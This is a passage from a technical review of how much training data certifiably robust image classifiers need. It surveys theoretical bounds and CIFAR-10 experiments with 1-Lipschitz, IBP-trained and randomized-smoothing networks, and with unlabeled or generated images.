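Here θ and −θ are the centres of the positive and negative classes, and g is a vector of independent standard Gaussian noise. The learner does not know θ. The length of θ is √d, so a typical coordinate of θ has size 1. The noise level σ is a fixed multiple of d^(1/4), which in high dimensions is far more than 1. A single coordinate of an example therefore carries almost no information about the label, but all d together carry a great deal.

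One labeled example is enough for good ordinary accuracy. The learner computes w = yx, which equals θ plus noise, and classifies new inputs by the sign of w·x. On a new example, the two copies of θ push the score toward the correct label by θ·θ = d. The product of the two noise vectors is a sum of d random terms of size σ², which mostly cancel and leave about σ²√d. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about √d/σ². If σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4), this ratio does not shrink as d grows, and the error is below 1%.

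An attacker who can shift every coordinate by ε will shift each one against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Since w is almost entirely noise, its weights have an average size of about 0.8σ, and the score falls by 0.8εσd. The signal is only d, so the attack succeeds unless ε is tiny. Averaging yx over n examples divides the noise in w by √n, and the signal exceeds the drop in score once n exceeds roughly 0.64ε²σ². That number grows like ε²√d, so increasing the radius ε from 2/255 to 8/255 would multiply it by 16.

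With d = 100 million (a greyscale image of 10,000 × 10,000 pixels), σ = 65 and ε = 0.5, the attacker can remove half of the difference between the class centres in a typical pixel. Training on one example gives an error of about 0.9% on clean inputs and practically 100% under attack. Training on about 875 examples reduces the error under attack to 1%.

A cleverer algorithm might need fewer, so Schmidt and colleagues also proved a lower bound for every algorithm. They draw θ at random from a standard Gaussian. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is

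m = n/(σ² + n) · (average of yx)

As far as anyone can tell from the training data, a new positive example comes from a Gaussian cloud centred on m, and a new negative one from an identical cloud centred on −m. If no coordinate of m is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract m from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both clouds then have their centre at zero, and no rule can tell them apart. The expected robust error of any algorithm is therefore at least

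½ · P( √(n/(σ² + n)) · max|vᵢ| ≤ ε )

where v is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. With 25 examples in the numerical case, this comes to 49.6%, about as bad as guessing. So every algorithm needs more than 25 examples to do appreciably better than a coin, although one was enough for ordinary accuracy. In general, the lower bound grows like ε²√d/log d, so simple averaging is close to the best possible rate.

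The averaging classifier is linear, and IBP is exact for linear classifiers, so its certified error equals its robust error and certification requires no extra data in this model.

The effect is much weaker at the dimension of CIFAR-10. With d = 3,072, noise that gives about 1% error from one example, and ε = 0.5 again, averaging needs about 13 examples, and the lower bound does not rule out that one is enough. The theorem describes how the number of examples needed grows with dimension, and it does not imply that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few. Schmidt and colleagues also note that the bound might not apply to real images if they are less noisy than the model assumes, or if the algorithm has prior knowledge about θ, for instance through its architecture.

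### When a simple nonlinearity removes the gap

In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, each coordinate of x is either +1 or −1 and matches the class pattern with probability ½ + τ, where τ is a fixed multiple of d^(−1/4). One example is again enough for good ordinary accuracy, but to be robust at radii comparable to τ, a linear classifier needs a number of examples that grows almost as fast as √d. Beyond a radius of 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, however much data it is trained on.

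But a learner can round every coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 before classifying. This undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a single example is enough for robustness too. Schmidt and colleagues tested this idea on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, by adding a fixed thresholding layer at the input. The layer greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness. A similar layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

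Rounding also suits IBP. For ε below 1, let a = 1 − ε and compute

r(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU((x + a)/(2a)))

This equals 1 whenever x is at least a, and 0 whenever x is at most −a. Each step has only one input, so IBP's bounds are exact, and the interval around a clean value of +1 or −1 shrinks to a single point. A network that IBP can certify perfectly can therefore learn this task from one example. The amount of data needed for robustness depends on both the distribution and whether the architecture suits it.

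### No Free Robustness

Schmidt and colleagues left open whether the gap could be larger than √d. Prach and Lampert proved that it can be exponential, in a theorem they call "No Free Robustness".

In this construction, the first d − 1 coordinates are independent coin flips with values +1 and −1, so they form a corner of a hypercube. A rule φ assigns a label of +1 or −1 to every corner. The last coordinate is δ·φ(corner), where δ is a very small number. The label can therefore be read directly from the last coordinate, where the signal is faint, or worked out from the first d − 1 coordinates, where the signal is strong but using it requires knowing φ.

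Ordinary classification is trivial, because the sign of the last coordinate is always correct. A classifier that rounds the first d − 1 coordinates to +1 or −1 and looks up φ is perfectly robust at every Euclidean radius below 1, but the learner has to infer φ from the examples.

The attacker sets the last coordinate to zero, which takes a perturbation of size δ. The learner now sees only the corner. If that corner occurred in the training data, the learner may remember its label. If not, the training data contain no information about it, because half of all possible rules assign +1 to this corner and half assign −1. The n examples cover at most n of the 2^(d−1) corners. Averaged over all rules, the robust error of any algorithm is therefore at least

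½ · (1 − n/2^(d−1)) = ½ − n/2^d

For n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, Prach and Lampert's recipe d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 gives d = 16 + 7 = 23. The hypercube then has 2²² = 4,194,304 corners. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, so the robust error is at least 49.4%.

More examples reduce the error, but slowly. After n random draws, the expected share of unseen corners is about e^(−n/2²²), and a learner that memorises every example guesses wrongly on half of those corners. Reducing the robust error to 1% therefore takes about 16.4 million examples, and each further coordinate doubles that number.

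Prach and Lampert also show that exponentially many examples are enough whenever the inputs lie in the unit cube and some classifier is perfectly robust at a max-norm radius δ. Examples from different classes must then be at least 2δ apart. Suppose a test point has a training example within δ. After a perturbation of at most δ/2, that example is at most 1.5δ away, and every example of another class is at least 1.5δ away. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example will therefore be right.

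It remains to count how many examples put a neighbour within δ of nearly every test point. Cut the cube into ⌈1/δ⌉^d boxes of side δ. The expected share of test points whose box contains no training example is at most the number of boxes divided by e·n, where e is 2.718. So 37 examples per box, or

n = 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d

are enough for 99% robust accuracy at radius δ/2. The distances themselves serve as a certificate, so this holds for certified accuracy as well. For pictures with 3,072 values and δ = 8/255, however, n is about 10^4,625. (The lower bound uses the Euclidean norm and the upper bound the max norm. In the Euclidean norm, the known upper bound grows even faster.)

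Photographs fill only a small part of the cube, so this count is far too pessimistic for them. From the distances between CIFAR-10 images, Prach and Lampert estimate an intrinsic dimension of about 28. Even so, they calculate that the dataset would need at least 10^31 other images for an image to have a neighbour at a Euclidean distance of about 1. This makes the nearest-neighbour method impractical, but networks can do better because they don't need a close neighbour for each image.

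The lower bound has a different weakness as a model of photographs. It averages over every possible rule φ, and nearly all of these are random tables without any pattern, whereas the labels of photographs do have patterns. CIFAR-10 may still share the construction's faint but useful signal. Prach and Lampert kept the first 16 and last 2,560 principal components of CIFAR-10, removing those in between. An ordinary network still classified 86% of the test pictures correctly, but a 1-Lipschitz network certified only 35%. Ordinary networks can therefore use directions in which pictures barely differ, while robust networks cannot.

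### Bounds for a whole class of functions

The theorems above each fix a distribution. Uniform bounds instead start from a class of functions, and limit the difference between training and test loss for all of them at once. A common measure of the size of a class is its Rademacher complexity, which captures how well its functions can match random labels. Give each of n examples a random sign sᵢ. The complexity is the average, over the random signs, of

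max over f of (1/n) Σ sᵢ f(xᵢ)

A low complexity guarantees a small generalization gap in the loss.

Robustness adds a term to this. For a linear classifier with weights w, the worst perturbation in the max norm lowers the correct class's lead by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. That amount is the same for every example, so it enters the sum multiplied by the average of n random signs, which has a typical size of 1/√n. The complexity therefore rises by at most

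ε · (largest ‖w‖₁ in the class) / √n

If the class limits the Euclidean length of w to 1, ‖w‖₁ can be as large as √d, and n must grow like ε²d to keep the extra term constant. If the class limits ‖w‖₁ directly, the extra term does not depend on the dimension. Yin and colleagues proved results of this kind in 2019. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) summarises them as showing that the complexity under attack is never smaller than the ordinary complexity and that it depends on the dimension.

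For CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, with weights of Euclidean length 1, the extra term is at most 1.74/√n. The ordinary complexity of the same class is about 28/√n, assuming a typical image vector is as long as that of a uniform mid-grey image. So for linear classifiers, this theory predicts that robust learning needs only slightly more data, which cannot explain a certified gap of 31 points.

The same calculation works for a bound-based loss, which is where it bears on certified training. In a linear network, IBP subtracts a radius that depends on the weights but not on the picture. The extra term is then at most the largest IBP radius in the class, divided by √n. If a class contains networks as loose as the ten-layer example in the second section, its extra term can be 32 times as large, and it takes 1,024 times as many examples to bring it back down. But training on the IBP loss drives the network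 towards small IBP radii. Within the part of the class that has small radii, the extra term is small too, so the restriction reduces the need for data. (Yin and colleagues also proved bounds for a relaxed adversarial loss in ReLU networks with one hidden layer.)

Without attacks, whether a class of functions can be learned at all depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite, picking the function in the class with the lowest training error works, given enough examples. Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that a finite VC dimension also suffices for robust learning, but only if the algorithm may return a classifier from outside the class, such as a majority vote among several members. For some classes, every algorithm restricted to returning a member of the class generalizes poorly under attack.

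Certified training returns a single network with the chosen architecture, which is a member of its class. In principle, it could therefore fail where a vote among networks would succeed, however many examples it is given. However, the theorem shows only that some classes have this problem, not that the class of networks used in certified training is one of them.

### Why unlabeled examples can help

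In the Gaussian model, the learner needs many examples to estimate θ precisely, and most of the information about θ is in the inputs. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that a few labels are enough if unlabeled examples are plentiful.

They rescale the noise so that n₀ labeled examples give an ordinary error of at most one third. Their method, self-training, first averages yx over the labeled examples to get a rough classifier. It then uses this classifier to guess labels for the unlabeled examples and averages again with the guessed labels.

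Wrong guesses do little harm. Each right guess contributes θ to the average and each wrong one contributes −θ, so if two thirds of the guesses are right, the average is θ/3 plus noise that shrinks as the number of unlabeled examples grows. The vector θ/3 is shorter than θ but points in the same direction, and a linear classifier depends only on the direction.

Let k = ε²√(d/n₀). The requirements for a robust error of 0.1% are as follows, with a worked case for d = 100 million, n₀ = 100 and ε = 0.5, where k = 250. (The theorems hold only when k is above a constant that Carmon and colleagues do not specify.)

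| | Labeled | Unlabeled | Worked case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm does better than about 50% robust error | up to n₀k/(8 ln d) | none | up to 169 labeled |
| Averaging reaches 0.1% | 4n₀k | none | 100,000 labeled |
| Self-training reaches 0.1% | n₀ | 288n₀k | 100 labeled and 7.2 million unlabeled |

In these bounds, self-training thus needs 72 times as many inputs as supervised averaging, but only a thousandth as many labels. Its final classifier is linear, so the guarantee again covers certified error.

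Robust learning needs more unlabeled examples when some of them are irrelevant. If only a share α of the unlabeled examples belongs to the two classes and the rest is pure noise, the number of relevant examples needed grows by a factor of 1/α and the total by 1/α². When half the inputs are irrelevant, the learner therefore needs four times as many in total. These results are a theoretical reason to expect gains from unlabeled or generated images, but also to be careful about their quality.

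### More data can widen a gap

Chen and colleagues train a standard and a robust linear classifier on the same n examples and compare their losses on unperturbed test data. They found models in which the gap between these two losses does not shrink steadily as the training set grows. This gap differs from the generalization gap, which is between performance on training and test data.

Their main model is again a pair of Gaussian clouds. In the simplest version, the class centres are at μ₀ and −μ₀ in every coordinate, and the noise level is σ₀. Each weight is limited to a fixed size, and the loss is −y(w·x). The robust learner uses a coordinate only if the average of yx in that coordinate is larger than ε, since the attacker could cancel a smaller average.

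If ε is larger than μ₀, more data brings the average closer to μ₀ and therefore below ε. The robust learner then drops coordinates that the standard learner still uses, and the gap between the two learners widens with every example. But an attacker this strong can move both class centres to zero, so no classifier could be robust.

Against a weaker attacker, with ε smaller than μ₀, the gap first widens and later shrinks to zero as examples are added. When σ₀ is twice μ₀, the theorem guarantees that the gap widens until there are about 6 examples for ε = 0.5μ₀, and about 24 for ε = 0.95μ₀. The widening lasts longer as ε approaches μ₀, the limit of what is possible, and as the noise σ₀ grows.

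None of this contradicts Schmidt and colleagues, because more data can raise robust accuracy while widening the gap in clean accuracy between standard and robust networks. The gap grows if the extra images help the standard network more, even when both networks improve. Clean accuracy is therefore an unreliable measure of whether a robust network needs more examples.

### Could the networks be too small?

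In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) offer a rival explanation for high robust test error. They argue that practical networks may be too small to express a rule that is robust on all pictures, even though they can fit the training pictures robustly.

Fitting the training data robustly takes relatively few weights. If the examples of the two classes are far enough apart, a ReLU network with about N·d weights, up to logarithmic factors, can provably classify N training examples of dimension d robustly. For CIFAR-10 that would be around 150 million weights.

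Li and colleagues prove that for some pairs of well-separated classes, every ReLU network has a substantial robust error over the whole distribution unless its size grows exponentially with the input dimension d. A flat plane separates these classes perfectly, so ordinary classification is easy. The theorem applies to any model whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with its number of weights.

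The proof uses nearly the same construction as Prach and Lampert's, with a grid in place of the hypercube. Each grid point gets an arbitrary label, and a tiny shift in the last coordinate reveals it. Once an attacker removes the shift, the network's weights must encode the label of each grid point. There are exponentially many grid points, and a network of moderate size can produce only a small fraction of the possible labelings, so for most labelings no setting of its weights is good enough.

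So one construction supports both explanations, but in the d = 23 case the shortage of data matters long before the shortage of weights. A robust network there has to store about 4.2 million labels. By the N·d estimate, this takes roughly 100 million weights before logarithmic factors, which is large but feasible. A training set of 50,000 examples contains only 1.2% of the labels.

The two explanations also imply different training errors as the training set grows. A network that is too small will eventually fail to fit the training set robustly. Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz networks fitted CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, so size was not yet the obstacle for them. For ReLU networks at 8/255, the training accuracies needed to tell whether size is the obstacle are missing.

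Li and colleagues show that if the data have a low intrinsic dimension k and meet some conditions on their shape, the required network size is exponential in roughly k instead of d. They also prove that this bound cannot improve much in general, because some classes on such data still require a network exponentially large in k.

### What restricting the class does

The theorems in *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) bear most directly on certified training, because they concern 1-Lipschitz networks. For functions with a given Lipschitz limit on a bounded region, and a loss that is itself Lipschitz, the lowest achievable loss on the training data converges to the lowest achievable loss on new data as the number of examples goes to infinity. Statisticians call this consistency. Ordinary networks have no such guarantee, but here it holds however large the network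 is, because the limit on the slope keeps the functions from bending sharply enough to memorise an unlimited number of points.

Consistency does not determine how many examples are needed. To study this, Béthune and colleagues consider two-class 1-Lipschitz classifiers that answer only when the score is at least m or at most −m. Two points with opposite answers must then be at least 2m apart, since the score cannot change faster than the input. The VC dimension is therefore finite and depends on how many points fit into the input region at that spacing. On a line of length 1 with m = 0.1, six points fit.

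In high dimensions, vastly more points fit. The lower limit that Béthune and colleagues derive for the VC dimension is

(1/m)^d · (volume of the region) / (volume of a ball with radius 1)

For the cube of all possible CIFAR-10 pictures and m = 36/255, this is more than 10^6,000. The theorem guarantees that some finite number of pictures is enough, but the number is too large to be useful in practice. Béthune and colleagues also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels. Because the labels followed no rule, its accuracy on new pictures could only be about 1%. At small margins, the Lipschitz limit evidently does not stop a network from memorising a dataset of ordinary size.

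Requiring larger margins restricts the class more. Béthune and colleagues control this with a temperature τ, which multiplies the scores before the loss is computed. A small τ has the same effect as a stricter Lipschitz limit. When they trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, those with a small τ had almost the same accuracy on training and validation images, but that accuracy soon levelled off because the networks underfitted. Networks with a larger τ fitted the training images better but needed more of them to close the gap between training and validation accuracy.

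Tightening the restriction raises the training error but lowers the generalization gap. As with the L1 penalty in the first section, the best strength depends on the amount of data, so a network may underfit only because its designer had too few examples to loosen the restriction.

This trade is worthwhile only if the restricted class still contains a good classifier. In Schmidt and colleagues' model with values of +1 and −1, linear classifiers are a restricted class, and no amount of data makes them robust beyond a radius of 3τ, where τ is the bias of each coordinate. With an added rounding step, one example is enough for robustness. For IBP, Baader and colleagues proved that good networks exist within the restriction, but there is no theorem on how many examples it takes to find them.

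## Does certified accuracy rise with more real training images?

Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that certified test accuracy at a small Euclidean radius rises by about 5 points each time the number of training images doubles, up to the full 50,000. Nobody appears to have run this experiment for ReLU networks trained with IBP.

### Subsets of three datasets

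The CIFAR-10 subsets range from 48 images to all 50,000. If the number of passes through the data stayed the same, a network with more images would also get more training steps, and the two effects would be mixed up. Prach and Lampert therefore kept total computation fixed by making the number of passes inversely proportional to the number of images. The 1-Lipschitz networks make 3,000 passes through the full dataset and about 3 million through the 48-image subset.

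Prach and Lampert trained two 1-Lipschitz networks, one convolutional and one fully connected with eight layers. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary convolutional network and used randomized smoothing, another way to get robustness guarantees. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture with an ordinary network and takes a majority vote. A larger majority guarantees that the result holds under larger perturbations. Prach and Lampert added noise with a standard deviation of 1/8 to every pixel value. At that noise level, a guarantee for radius 36/255 requires the winning class to get about 87% of the votes if one rival gets all the others. They used 1,000 noisy copies per picture, so their figures for this method are statistical estimates.

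The curves for MNIST and CIFAR-100 have different shapes. The CIFAR-100 curve is almost flat with few images, because the networks do little better than chance. The MNIST curve flattens with many images, as certified accuracy approaches 100%. Prach and Lampert conclude that certified accuracy follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the number of images, and that CIFAR-10 is on the steep middle part. This is plausible, but they combined three datasets to get the S, and none of them shows all of it.

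Extrapolations depend on the shape of the curve. The convolutional network reaches 62% certified accuracy with all 50,000 images. If it kept gaining 5 points per doubling, it would reach 90% with about 2.4 million images. If it instead followed a logistic curve (a common formula for an S-shaped curve) with the same slope at 50,000 images, it would need about 13 million. Brau and colleagues also doubt that adding data can keep helping indefinitely.

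The convolutional and fully connected 1-Lipschitz networks perform almost equally well on all three datasets if they train for long enough. This is surprising, because convolutional layers apply the same small filter everywhere in an image, which normally gives them a large advantage. Prach and Lampert infer that building this structure into a network doesn't help much with robust classification. But randomized smoothing uses an ordinary convolutional network and does better than both, so the problem may be specific to 1-Lipschitz convolutions.

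Extra computation raises certified accuracy much less than extra data does. Prach and Lampert trained on all 50,000 images for between 24 and 30,000 passes, a range of slightly more than ten doublings. The certified accuracies in their plot span less than 25 points, so each doubling adds less than 2.5 points on average, and the gains shrink as training gets longer. Ten doublings of the data, from 48 images to 50,000, add about 50 points.

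### Strong and weak directions

Prach and Lampert suspect that robust networks need more data because they can't use some of the most informative parts of a picture. To look for the kind of faint but useful signal their hypercube theorem relies on, they computed the 3,072 principal components of CIFAR-10's training images, kept only some of them, and converted the result back into pictures. They then trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on these pictures, both with augmentation.

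| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary, clean, test | 1-Lipschitz, certified, test | Ordinary, clean, training | 1-Lipschitz, certified, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% | 99% | 64% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% | 100% | 89% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 100% | 9% |
| 2,049–3,072 | 0.02% | 39% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% | 100% | 65% |
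| All | 100% | 94% | 62% | 100% | 93% |

Components 513 to 3,072 (third row) contain only 2% of the variance, but they are enough for 85% clean accuracy. The 1-Lipschitz network certifies 9% of the images on these components, which is no better than giving the same answer every time.

A rough calculation shows why. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a typical picture is about 14 away from the average picture in Euclidean distance. It differs from the average by about 2.9 along each of the first 16 principal components, 0.3 along each of components 17 to 512, and 0.04 along each of the rest. The perturbation radius is 0.14, so an attacker can erase this difference along any one of the components after 512, but can barely change it along one of the first 16.

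A 1-Lipschitz network can robustly fit the strong directions (the first 16 components), but even the ordinary network classifies only 43% of test images correctly using them alone. Adding the weak directions doubles the ordinary network's accuracy but raises certified test accuracy by only 4 points.

However, the second row suggests that the weak directions explain little of the difference between the two kinds of network. With only the first 512 components, the ordinary network still gets 91%, and the 1-Lipschitz network certifies 61%. Removing the 2,560 weakest directions therefore narrows the difference only from 32 points to 30. Most of the difficulty of robust classification must lie in the first 512 components, perhaps because many of those are also rather weak, at about twice the perturbation radius.

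It is also unclear whether more training images would help with the strongest directions. An image reduced to 16 components is very blurry, and 43% may be close to the best accuracy possible with it. If so, test accuracy is poor because the images lack information that more examples would not supply. Training on subsets of the 16-component images would help to show whether the limit is missing information or too few examples, but Prach and Lampert varied the number of training images only for complete images.

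### Why the logarithm?

Prach and Lampert say that they don't know why accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of images, but they offer two intuitions. The first assumes that the answer for a test picture depends on only a few training pictures, such as its k nearest neighbours. If the training pictures arrive in random order, the nth one is among the k nearest so far with probability k/n. Going from n₁ to n₂ pictures therefore changes the set of neighbours about

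k/(n₁ + 1) + … + k/n₂ ≈ k · ln(n₂/n₁)

times. Each doubling gives about 0.69k changes, whether it adds 100 pictures or 25,000. If later changes help no more than earlier ones, a doubling can add at most a constant amount of accuracy.

The second intuition is about distance. Suppose the chance that a random picture lies within distance r of a test picture is proportional to r^D, where D is the intrinsic dimension of the data. The distance to the nearest of n training pictures is then proportional to

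n^(−1/D) = e^(−ln(n)/D) ≈ 1 − ln(n)/D

where the approximation holds as long as ln(n) is much smaller than D. So the distance falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of n grows. Prach and Lampert measured this distance on CIFAR-10 and found such a line, which is where their intrinsic dimension of about 28 comes from. If certified accuracy improves steadily as the nearest training picture gets closer, it should grow with the logarithm too. They found some support for this: 1-Lipschitz networks do better on average on test pictures with a nearby training picture, at least if nearness means a small angle between the pictures.

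Their estimate of 10³¹ images for a nearest-neighbour classifier comes from the same formula. With D = 28, doubling the dataset brings the nearest neighbour only 2.4% closer, and halving the distance takes 2²⁸ (about 270 million) times as many images. Their estimate implies that the nearest neighbour is now about 8.7 away, so reducing the distance to about 1 takes slightly more than three halvings.

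A distance of 1 is stricter than necessary, though. The nearest-neighbour rule is robust at radius 36/255 whenever the closest image of a wrong class is at least 0.28 farther away than the closest image of the right class, which can be true even if both are far away.

### Would the curve rise for any learner?

Both intuitions would apply equally well to an ordinary network, so a rising curve may not be evidence that certifiably trained networks are especially short of data.

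The slope alone does not show that robust networks benefit unusually from more data. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 10% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the curve has to start near there. Going from 48 images to 50,000 takes about ten doublings, so any method that starts near 10% and ends at 62% must gain about 5 points per doubling on average. The ordinary network ends at 94% accuracy. Prach and Lampert show its curve only as a plot, but its average slope is steeper than that of the robust networks unless it already exceeds 42% accuracy with 48 images, or about five per class.

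At 50,000 images, more data should help the 1-Lipschitz network much more than the ordinary one. The ordinary network has only 6 points left to gain, so at most one more doubling of the dataset could add 5 points. The 1-Lipschitz network has 38 points left to gain, and its accuracy is still rising steeply as the dataset grows.

A curve can also level off far below 100%, as clean accuracy did when Béthune and colleagues restricted their 1-Lipschitz networks with a low loss temperature. Certified validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 follows the same pattern. The table's last column gives clean accuracy with the full dataset.

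| Temperature | 1,000 images | 5,000 | 12,500 | 50,000 | Clean, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 38.2% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 31.3% | 39.8% | 42.1% | 43.3% | 51.0% |
| 2 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 41.6% | 44.6% | 56.8% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 34.0% | 38.4% | 42.9% | 62.1% |
| 8 | 25.4% | 26.2% | 28.0% | 30.8% | 62.8% |

Quadrupling the data from 12,500 to 50,000 images adds only 0.6 points at a temperature of 0.5, but 4.5 points at a temperature of 4. The curve does not keep rising for every learner, so the steady rise that Prach and Lampert found is evidence against over-regularization as the main limit on their networks.

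Their gain of 5 points per doubling does not hold for every 1-Lipschitz network. The networks of Béthune and colleagues gain only about 1.3 points per doubling between 12,500 and 50,000 images, even with the best temperature chosen for each dataset size. Both teams used 1-Lipschitz networks, the same images and the same radius. But Béthune and colleagues trained for 300 passes instead of 3,000, without augmentation, and reached 44.6% instead of 62%. The gain from extra data evidently depends on how a network is trained.

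More data can even lower certified accuracy. At a temperature of 8 and the larger radius of 108/255, it fell from 9.2% with 1,000 training images to 2.0% with 50,000. Meanwhile, the share of images on which the network withstood attacks rose from 22.7% to 38.8%. The network probably became more robust, but its margins became too small to prove it. Training at a high temperature does little to enlarge margins, so the extra images mostly improved clean accuracy, which rose from 37.8% to 62.8%.

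Randomized smoothing is a more serious problem for the view that data are the bottleneck. In *Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks*, Prach (2025) calls the gap between the estimated robust accuracy of smoothing and that of 1-Lipschitz networks "huge", and concludes that the same limited data allow better models. Smoothing also produces a 1-Lipschitz function, so Prach suggests training a 1-Lipschitz network to imitate that function.

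If the estimates are right, 50,000 images are enough to find a 1-Lipschitz function with clearly more than 62% certified accuracy, but current training of 1-Lipschitz networks fails to find it. The amount of data still matters, since smoothing also improves with more images. Certified accuracy could then rise through either more data or better use of the existing data. Prach and Lampert's claim that the amount of data is the main factor holds relative to the other factors they varied within 1-Lipschitz networks, which were training time and the choice between two architectures.

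### Networks trained with IBP

We found no comparable experiment on networks trained with IBP or its weakened versions. Mao, Müller and colleagues varied the networks' width and depth and the size of the propagated box, and Kaulen and colleagues searched over training settings. The effects of these choices are therefore much better documented than the effect of the number of training images.

The slope for 1-Lipschitz networks can't fill this gap because it comes from a different norm, a much smaller set of allowed changes for most pixels, and networks that are certifiably correct on 93% of their training images. If the IBP loss limits a ReLU network at 8/255, its curve should be nearly flat beyond 5,000 images, like the curve for a temperature of 0.5. If a lack of data limits the network, the curve should still be rising at 50,000.

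An experimenter would have to adjust the weight of the IBP loss for each subset. With one fixed weight, an IBP curve could flatten merely because that weight was too strict for the larger subsets. Béthune and colleagues found that the best temperature was 1 with 1,000 images and 2 with 50,000, so the larger dataset favoured a weaker restriction.

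## How much do unlabeled and generated images add?

Extra images without human labels have raised the certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 by 3 to 9 points at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, and by 2 to 3 points at a max-norm radius of 8/255. Researchers use them to go beyond CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, where the curve in the previous section ends. The gains suggest that these networks need more data. But most of the extra images come from a generator trained on the same 50,000 images, so they are not new data in the ordinary sense.

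### Robust self-training

An experimenter obtains extra images, labels them, and mixes them with the original images in every training batch. The labels can come from an ordinary classifier. For synthetic images, the experimenter can instead choose which class to generate and use that class as the label.

Carmon and colleagues introduced the version with an ordinary classifier in 2019 and called it robust self-training. It works like their self-training in the Gaussian model, except that the second step uses a robust loss. Once a standard network has guessed the labels, a second network trains from scratch to minimise

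(robust loss on labeled images) + w · (robust loss on extra images with guessed labels)

where a small w reduces the influence of the guessed labels. The network that guesses the labels doesn't need to be robust, because nobody has perturbed the extra images.

Their extra images were 500,000 photographs that an image classifier selected from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. They certified the network with randomized smoothing and trained it with a loss that penalises changes in its predicted probabilities under Gaussian noise. The extra photographs raised certified accuracy in the Euclidean norm by 5 points over the same method with labeled images only.

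Other experiments by Carmon and colleagues help to explain this gain. When they trained a network on the same photographs with an ordinary loss, it reached 96.4% clean accuracy but classified none of the test pictures correctly under attacks at a max-norm radius of 8/255. With a form of adversarial training, it classified 62.5% correctly under these attacks, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier method. Extra images therefore help robustness only if the loss trains the network to be robust.

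The other experiment used SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers with 73,000 labeled training images and 531,000 extra ones. Adding the extra images without their labels raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most 1 more. Most of the gain therefore came from the images rather than their labels, as the theory of the Gaussian model predicts.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reused the 500,000 photographs for another kind of smoothed classifier. Each training step uses either a batch of labeled images or a batch with guessed labels, and multiplies the loss on guessed labels by 0.1, 0.5 or 1.

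All of these photographs are real, so the experiments are good evidence that smoothed classifiers benefit from more data. The evidence for networks with deterministic certificates comes almost entirely from generated images.

### Four architectures

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from pictures, and it generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Altstidl and colleagues took 1, 5 or 10 million images from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's training set, and used them to train four Lipschitz architectures. SortNet and ℓ∞-dist Net are built for the max norm, and LOT and GloroNet for the Euclidean norm. GloroNet controls its Lipschitz limit through the loss instead of fixing it in every layer.

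In each epoch the networks trained on 15,000 real and 35,000 generated images, a ratio that had worked best in a preliminary experiment. An epoch was therefore as long as one with the 50,000 real images alone. This is a strength of the design, because runs with the same number of epochs used the same amount of computation.

The table shows certified test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the largest gain between two runs that differed only in the generated images. The two columns before it compare the best networks overall, which may differ in size, training time or dropout.

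| Architecture | Radius | Best without generated images | Best with them | Largest gain at equal settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | max norm, 8/255 | 34.25% | 37.53% | 3.53 points |
| SortNet | max norm, 8/255 | 39.72% | 41.78% | 5.28 points |
| LOT | Euclidean, 36/255 | 64.53% | 69.05% | 5.03 points |
| GloroNet | Euclidean, 36/255 | 65.21% | 68.12% | 2.91 points |

The paper's headline gain of 5.28 points for SortNet is relative to a weak baseline, a network without dropout that certified only 36.50%. The gain over the best SortNet trained without generated images is 2.06 points.

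The same caution applies to CIFAR-100, where SortNet's certified accuracy rose by 8.08 points, from 9.20% to 17.28%. That network also had no dropout, and Altstidl and colleagues did not train one with dropout for comparison. The other three architectures gained between 1.1 and 3.6 points on CIFAR-100.

Extra training images can raise certified accuracy by helping the network classify more test images correctly or certify more of those it already gets right. LOT mainly classified more images correctly. Its clean accuracy rose by about 4 points, and the distribution of its certified radii hardly changed. SortNet's gain came mainly from certifying more of the images it already got right. On CIFAR-100 its clean accuracy rose by less than 3 points while its certified accuracy nearly doubled, and on CIFAR-10 its certified radii grew considerably. Too little training data can therefore leave margins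 too small on test images, even when clean accuracy hardly suffers.

### Why do ten million images help no more than one million?

The number of generated images made almost no difference. The largest LOT network certified 68.93% of test images when trained with 1 million generated images, 69.05% with 5 million and 69.03% with 10 million. ℓ∞-dist Net did best with 1 million. Beyond the first million, these results don't support Brau and colleagues' claim that certified accuracy improves monotonically with the number of generated samples.

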